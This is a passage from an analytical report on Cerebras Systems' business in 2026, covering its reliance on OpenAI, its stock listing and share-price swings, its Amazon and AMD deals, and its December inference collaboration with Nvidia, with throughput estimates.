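Management expects OpenAI's share of revenue to decline gradually, according to Yang. Cerebras has signed other large customers to reduce that share. Service through Amazon's cloud is due in the first quarter of 2027, and Microsoft revenue is expected to begin around the same time. Cerebras hasn't disclosed how much either company will buy. Once all 750 megawatts are running, OpenAI will pay $5 billion to $6.7 billion a year, and its share will fall to half only if the other customers together spend as much. They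 spent perhaps $150 million in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $600 million.

OpenAI is in some ways a better customer to depend on than G42 was. It has committed itself for years, while Cerebras's hardware sales in Abu Dhabi depended on repeat orders. G42's investment also brought a national security review. But the older customers paid far ahead of delivery, whereas OpenAI's advance was a loan. Cerebras still held $354 million in customer deposits at the end of 2025, and had used up almost a third of them by June.

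## Cerebras as competitor and partner of Nvidia

On December 1, 2026, Cerebras and Nvidia announced that they would combine their machines for some inference work. According to Inquisitr, investors had heard for two years that Cerebras was one of the few companies that could challenge Nvidia. It cites Barron's view that the agreement turned Nvidia's biggest threat into an ally.

### How far Cerebras challenges Nvidia

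Cerebras barely challenges Nvidia in sales. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $136 million, while Nvidia reported $57.0 billion for August to October 2025, about 420 times as much. Cerebras's quarterly revenue had grown 55%, to $210.8 million, by the third quarter of 2026, according to 24/7 Wall St., but Nvidia had been taking in that much about every eight hours a year earlier.

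Analysts expect Cerebras's revenue to keep growing fast. In June, S&P Global (2026) put their average forecast at $832 million for 2026 and $19.7 billion for 2030. The 2026 forecast already looks too low, since Cerebras now expects $940 million to $960 million. The 2030 forecast is about a third of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2025.

In independent tests of open-weight models, Cerebras was usually four to eight times as fast as GPU services. Cerebras plans to preview its next system, the CS-5, in early summer 2027, with a target of up to 10,000 tokens per second per user, more than twice the speed claimed for the CS-4. But OpenAI has since offered its fastest modes on Nvidia's GPUs, so Cerebras's speed lead may be smaller for a customer with very good engineers. S&P Global also questions whether the wafer can stay efficient as models grow. That doubt is reasonable, because a CS-4 wafer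 has no more memory than a CS-3 wafer.

Cerebras made most of its progress in 2026 by winning customers. Four days after the company's stock-market listing in May, Feldman told Bloomberg Intelligence that OpenAI had only two suppliers of AI processors in production, Cerebras and Nvidia. This is plausible for that date, since AMD was not due to deliver its first gigawatt until the second half of the year. Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft have also signed agreements with Cerebras. StorageNewsletter (2026) lists smaller customers, including the payments company Block, the design software company Figma and the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike uses Cerebras to check business traffic with language models, and it clearly needs speed for this non-coding work because a slow model would delay the traffic.

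None of Cerebras's big customers has stopped using Nvidia's chips, though, and Cerebras still relies heavily on one of them, OpenAI. Prior reports that OpenAI accounted for 34% of Cerebras's third-quarter revenue.

Nvidia's advantage in software is harder to measure. Programmers have used CUDA, Nvidia's system for writing GPU programs, since 2007, and much AI software depends on it. Sirois (2026), in an article for 24/7 Wall St. about Nvidia's "software trap", argues that developers' reliance on CUDA protects Nvidia more than faster chips could threaten it. The argument works for a laboratory that buys machines and writes its own programs. It is much weaker for a company that rents a finished model through the cloud, because its programmers don't write code for the chip and can switch suppliers by changing a few lines of their own.

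Cerebras's sales are consistent with that distinction. Its third-quarter cloud revenue rose 265% from a year earlier, while hardware revenue fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million. CUDA is only one possible reason, since the deduction for shares given to customers also lowers reported revenue and Cerebras has been steering its business towards the cloud. Cerebras still has a software problem when it sells tokens, because it has to adapt each new model to the wafer at its own expense.

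### New money and a stock-market listing

Investors valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion in September 2025. In February 2026, three weeks after OpenAI and Cerebras announced their deal, Cerebras sold about $1 billion of preferred shares at a valuation of about $23 billion, although it had not released a new chip in the meantime.

Cerebras began trading on Nasdaq on May 14, after selling shares at $185 each. Most reports of the listing put the proceeds at $5.55 billion, from 30 million shares at that price, while Cerebras's own accounts give $6.4 billion. Both figures are probably right, because the difference is almost exactly 15%, the extra amount that banks in a share offering usually have the option to buy.

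The shares reached $386.34 on the first day, their highest price so far. 杨 gives Cerebras's market value at its debut as nearly $95 billion. That figure must include shares that employees and customers were entitled to but did not yet own, because the 226.5 million shares outstanding in June would have been worth only $87.5 billion even at $386.34.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
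| May 13 | Cerebras sets the offering price | $185 |
| May 14 | First day of trading | Peak of $386.34 |
| June | First-quarter results | Down 10% |
| August 12 | Second-quarter results | Down 17% to 20% |
| Week to October 2 | Reports that OpenAI ran a fast mode on Nvidia GPUs | Down 20% |
| October 5 | First trading day after Altman called Cerebras "a close partner" | Up more than 10% at one point |
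| November 12 | Third-quarter results and Microsoft contract | Up almost 18% in late trading |
| November 30 | Last close before the Nvidia announcement | About $100 |
| December 1 | Nvidia collaboration | Up more than 19% |
| December 4 | Report that OpenAI's revenue was below target | Down almost 18%, to $105.36 |

At a share price of $105.36, investors who bought in the offering were down 43%, while the private investors who paid $89.02 a share in February were still up 18%.

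### What the share price can show

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn and what they will pay for those earnings. Cerebras's share price depends on the quality of its chip, but also on the cost of data centres, the number of new shares and how much cash OpenAI has. It moved by almost a fifth twice in the first four days of December, although the company was selling the same machines throughout. The first move followed an announcement that included no benchmarks, and the second followed news about another company's revenue.

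Even the reasons for a particular share price move can be uncertain. In August, SiliconANGLE's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems' stock plunges, despite posting solid earnings and guidance* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *Cerebras shares plunge nearly 20% after missing earnings expectations* covered the same fall but gave opposite verdicts on the results. According to the second headline, hardware sales fell while cloud revenue rose 281%, so investors could find support for either view.

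The October fall had the most to do with technology. Investors took OpenAI's use of Nvidia GPUs as a sign that it had found a better way to get fast answers. They may have been right, but they were relying on a few press reports. A short post by Altman with no technical content was enough to start a recovery. Analysts at Citi left their revenue forecasts through 2028 unchanged that week. They were more concerned that Cerebras's falling gross margin could hurt the shares further until it stopped falling.

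Lower sales expectations don't explain the shares' long slide since May either. Cerebras raised its 2026 forecast twice, and it now expects more revenue than analysts did in June. According to Prior, the shares traded at about 12 times forecast annual sales on December 4, compared with an average of 32 times since the listing. Investors had become less willing to pay for each dollar of expected sales, probably because they doubted that OpenAI's money would arrive or that it would leave much profit. The 11 analysts Prior cites had an average price target of $210.18, twice the market price, but neither figure measures how well the wafer performs.

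### Amazon's agreement and its delay

Amazon was the first large cloud company to agree to install Cerebras systems in its own data centres. Amazon (2026) announced the plan on March 13, when the contract was still a term sheet. Servers with Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, would process the prompts, Cerebras CS-3 systems would generate the answers, and Amazon's network would connect them. Customers would use the service through Amazon Bedrock, which rents out AI models. David Brown, a vice president at Amazon's cloud division, promised inference "an order of magnitude faster" than anything then available.

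The agreement with Amazon, two months before Cerebras's listing, let the company show investors a second famous customer alongside OpenAI, and one that designs its own chips. Amazon could have tried to speed up its Trainium chip instead, so its decision to add an unfamiliar machine suggests that its engineers could not soon match that machine's speed.

Amazon promised the service within "the next couple of months", but by August Cerebras expected it to launch in the first quarter of 2027, at least seven months late. Connecting two very different machines may have taken longer than planned, or Cerebras may not have had enough systems to spare. The shortage of buildings that has delayed OpenAI's capacity is an unlikely cause, because Amazon is providing the data centres.

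Amazon could lose its head start because of the delay. It had announced that it would be the first cloud company with the combined system, which would be available only through Bedrock. Oracle plans to offer Cerebras inference in its cloud in 2027, and Feldman expects revenue from Microsoft in the first quarter, Wheatley reports. Those services may not use the combined design, but that may not matter to customers who only want fast answers.

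Amazon planned to run open models and its own Nova models on the Cerebras hardware. It didn't mention Anthropic's Claude models, although it sells them through Bedrock and Anthropic is one of the largest users of Trainium. The omission fits the guess that Anthropic is among the competitors OpenAI's contract bars Cerebras from serving, but it is weak evidence, because Amazon may have started with models that its own engineers could adapt freely.

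Amazon has little financial reason to promote Cerebras. Its promised warrant lets it buy 2.7 million shares at $100 each, which would have brought a gain of only about $14 million at the December 4 price. On December 1, the day of the Nvidia announcement, Amazon unveiled its own inference chip, Trainium3SR, which Prior describes as a competitor to Cerebras. If the chip is fast enough, Amazon could eventually do without Cerebras's wafers.

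### Nvidia's deal with Groq

Nvidia had begun addressing the demand for faster answers before OpenAI's order became public. In December 2025 it agreed to pay about $20 billion to license technology from Groq, and most of Groq's staff moved to Nvidia. Groq's chips, like the Cerebras wafer, keep a model's weights in SRAM, but they are ordinary in size. Each first-generation chip held only 230 megabytes, so it would take about 190 of them to match the memory on one wafer. An operator has to link hundreds of chips to run a large model.

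TBPN Digest's *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman* (2026) summarises a January 12 interview in which Feldman claimed Nvidia's deal with Groq as a victory. He argued that Nvidia had spent $20 billion on the second-best inference company, which confirmed that fast inference was a market of its own. Feldman had a commercial interest in ranking Groq second, as he was about to announce the largest contract in Cerebras's history. But the price does support his claim about the market. Nvidia had the world's best-selling GPUs and still paid more for Groq's technology than investors had thought all of Cerebras was worth three months earlier.

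This is also the best evidence that Cerebras influenced Nvidia's products, although it is indirect. Cerebras and Groq had both shown that customers would pay extra for tokens from SRAM-based chips. Nvidia may have been reacting to Groq's success, or to requests from its own customers, rather than to Cerebras.

The product that followed, the LPX, is a system built from newer Groq chips. No published test compares it with a Cerebras system on the same model, so which is faster is unknown. The LPX's existence may matter more to Cerebras than its exact speed, because customers who want to generate text very quickly can now buy a system for that from Nvidia, along with the GPUs, software and support they already use.

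Nvidia has also been making its GPUs faster. Cerebras's comparison of the CS-4 with Nvidia's Rubin GPU implies that Rubin has a memory bandwidth of about 21.5 terabytes per second, 2.7 times the B200's, while Cerebras only doubled its own. For a 70-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight, this raises the bandwidth limit for one user from 57 tokens per second on a B200 to about 154 on a Rubin. That is still much slower than a wafer, but some customers who found 57 tokens per second too slow may be content with 154, especially when they can increase the speed further by splitting the work across several GPUs.

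### AMD, Amazon and Google

Other companies challenge Nvidia on a much larger scale than Cerebras does. According to Dolphin Research's *AMD (Trans)* (2026), AMD expected revenue of about $13 billion for the third quarter of 2026, more than 60 times Cerebras's. That figure includes processors for personal computers and game consoles. But AMD's GPUs can do almost everything Nvidia's can, including training, and OpenAI has agreed to buy eight times as much computing capacity, measured in megawatts, from AMD as from Cerebras.

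Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses them to train and run its Gemini models. It also rents them out, and in October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of them. Ironwood, the TPU generation Google introduced that year, has 192 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of about 7.4 terabytes per second, so it resembles Nvidia's B200 much more than Cerebras's wafer. Amazon's Trainium has a similar role, and Anthropic trains models on it.

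| Company | Product | Where it keeps the weights | AI laboratories that have ordered or use it | Relationship with Cerebras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs | HBM | OpenAI and many others | Competitor, and partner for prefill |
| Nvidia | LPX | SRAM | Not disclosed | Direct competitor in decode |
| AMD | Instinct GPUs | HBM | OpenAI | Partner for prefill |
| Amazon | Trainium | HBM | Anthropic, OpenAI | Customer, partner for prefill, and competitor |
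| Google | TPUs | HBM | Google, Anthropic | Competitor |

The other companies whose chips use HBM compete with Nvidia for most kinds of AI work, including the cheap, high-volume inference that serves ordinary users. Cerebras competes for inference customers who pay for speed. That market is smaller, but AMD, Google and Amazon had no obviously superior product for it when OpenAI was choosing a supplier.

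### The collaboration of December 2026

In the first joint system, Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 racks, each with 72 GPUs, process the prompt, and Cerebras CS-3 systems generate the answer. Nvidia's Dynamo schedules the work, and Peddie reports that a Cerebras program, KVPortal, moves the stored results of processing the prompt from the GPUs to the CS-3 systems. The weakness of this arrangement, according to GeekRadar's *NVIDIA and Cerebras split an AI answer between two machines* (2026), is that every request now has to wait for the network between the machines.

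The companies have published a reference design, a plan that data-centre operators can follow to install both kinds of machine in a single cluster. Nvidia announced that the system would be available in Cerebras's cloud before the end of 2026 and that deployments in customers' data centres had begun. The companies plan to combine Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks with the CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027. They are also exploring NVLink Fusion, an Nvidia programme that lets other companies' chips use the fast links between its GPUs. Using those links would help with the slow connections into a Cerebras wafer.

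Voltgrid News' *Cerebras-NVIDIA Collaboration* (2026) notes that the announcement included no benchmarks, power figures or named customers, and The News International's *NVIDIA and Cerebras team up on disaggregated AI inference for agents* (2026) adds that the companies did not disclose the financial terms. OpenAI is an obvious candidate to use the system because it already rents both Nvidia and Cerebras machines, but it has not said that it will.

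Nvidia claims more fast tokens per megawatt but gives no number, whereas AMD gave one for its similar partnership with Cerebras. In July, AMD (2026) announced that its Helios racks would do the prefill for Cerebras wafers and that the combination would generate up to five times as many tokens per watt as wafers working alone. According to a footnote, the companies modelled this result and did not measure it. The figure is not a comparison with GPUs. It also implies that wafers waste a lot of electricity when they have to read long prompts.

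The earlier example based on the MeshRT experiments allows a rough check. For a request with a 10,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, the wafers need 36 milliseconds of machine time, about 30 for the prompt and 6 for the answer. H200 GPUs with about the same total rated power would need only 1.4 milliseconds for the prompt. If the GPUs process the prompt and the wafers generate the answer, each request takes less than 8 milliseconds of machine time in total.

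| Who does the work | Machine time per request | Tokens per second for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers only, set for throughput | 36 ms | 564 |
| H200 GPUs only | 9 ms | 107 |
| GPUs read, wafers write, set for throughput | 8 ms | 564 |
| GPUs read, wafers write, set for speed | 19 ms | 1,647 |

When each request takes less machine time, the same electricity can serve more requests. The combination handles almost five times as many requests as the wafers alone, which is close to the figure AMD and Cerebras modelled. Compared with the GPUs alone, it handles only slightly more requests but serves each user five times as fast. At the fastest setting, it handles about half as many.

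The estimate leaves out the transfer between the machines and has the same limits as the MeshRT results. The GB300 is also much better than the H200. Using it would considerably reduce the machine time of a GPU-only system but help the joint system much less, because most of that system's work runs on the wafers. The joint system is therefore unlikely to be the cheapest way to generate text, but it could make very fast generation far less expensive than it has been.

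### Has Nvidia conceded decode to the wafer?

The design is the main reason to think so. Nvidia's GPUs can generate text, and the company sells the LPX to customers who want it faster. Yet in this system Nvidia leaves all text generation to a competitor's chip, and it plans to do the same with the next two Cerebras generations. Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's business with large data centres, said the collaboration provides "long-context, extremely low-latency inference". He is unlikely to have praised it in those terms if he thought customers could get the same thing from GPUs.

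But any concession by Nvidia is narrow. The announcement places the joint system in the "premium range" of the inference market. Nvidia still offers its GPUs for both stages of inference in the rest of the market, and it still sells the LPX. In the autumn it advertised OpenAI's Ultrafast mode, which generates text on Blackwell GPUs, as proof of what its hardware could do.

Nvidia also had a commercial reason for the deal, whatever it thought of the wafer. Prior suggests that Nvidia would rather run half of an agent's work than lose all of it to a rival. Customers who had decided to buy wafers would still need machines for prefill, and AMD would sell those machines if Nvidia didn't. By December, Cerebras had already arranged for AMD and Amazon to supply machines for that half of the work.

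"Half" may be too high, though. In the example above, the GPUs account for less than a fifth of the machine time. With a 96,000-token prompt, which is typical for coding agents, they would account for about two-thirds if they had to process all of it, but agents reuse most of their earlier text. Nvidia's share of such a system could therefore range from small to dominant, depending on how much of each prompt is new.

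On balance, the commercial motive explains more of Nvidia's behaviour than a change of mind about the technology does. Nvidia gave up very little, since it can sell GPUs into these systems and still compete with them. But it would not have needed to join if customers had no interest in wafer-scale chips, so the deal shows that Nvidia takes that demand seriously.

### Does Cerebras now depend on Nvidia?

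Cerebras used to offer a complete alternative to GPUs. In the joint system it supplies one stage, and Nvidia, a rival that would like to replace it, supplies the other. Nvidia's engineers will learn how customers use the wafers and where they fall short, which is useful for developing the LPX. If Cerebras adopts NVLink Fusion, it will also rely on Nvidia for the connection between the machines.

The partnership also weakens one of Cerebras's best selling points. Feldman hoped to win buyers who faced long waits for GPUs, but a customer who wants the joint system has to wait for both the GPUs and Cerebras's wafers. The wafers don't need HBM but the GPUs do, so the joint system exposes Cerebras to some of the shortages it had avoided. When Cerebras installs the system in its own cloud, it will presumably have to buy the GPUs from Nvidia, while it is already looking for ways to finance its own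 machines.

However, Cerebras can choose between suppliers. AMD's Helios racks can also process prompts, and Cerebras planned to put them in its own data centres in the second half of 2026. Amazon's Trainium will do this on Bedrock. The wafers can still process prompts themselves, as they have since the cloud service opened, but they use more electricity. Nvidia can't easily take Dynamo away because the software is open source. Cerebras now needs other companies' GPUs or similar chips to serve long prompts economically, but it doesn't depend on Nvidia for them.

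That independence is partly theoretical for now. Amazon's version is months late, and moving a working system from Nvidia to AMD would mean adapting and retesting the software. Customers may also insist on Nvidia because they already own its GPUs and know how to run them. If most orders for the joint system come from such customers, Nvidia will have considerable influence over what Cerebras can sell and when.

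Nvidia's own LPX could also replace the CS-3 in this division of labour, and Nvidia would then keep the revenue from both stages. To keep its place in the system, Cerebras has to stay clearly faster, or clearly cheaper at the same speed. It can do little about Nvidia's prices or marketing, so much depends on whether the CS-4 and CS-5 arrive on time and perform as promised.
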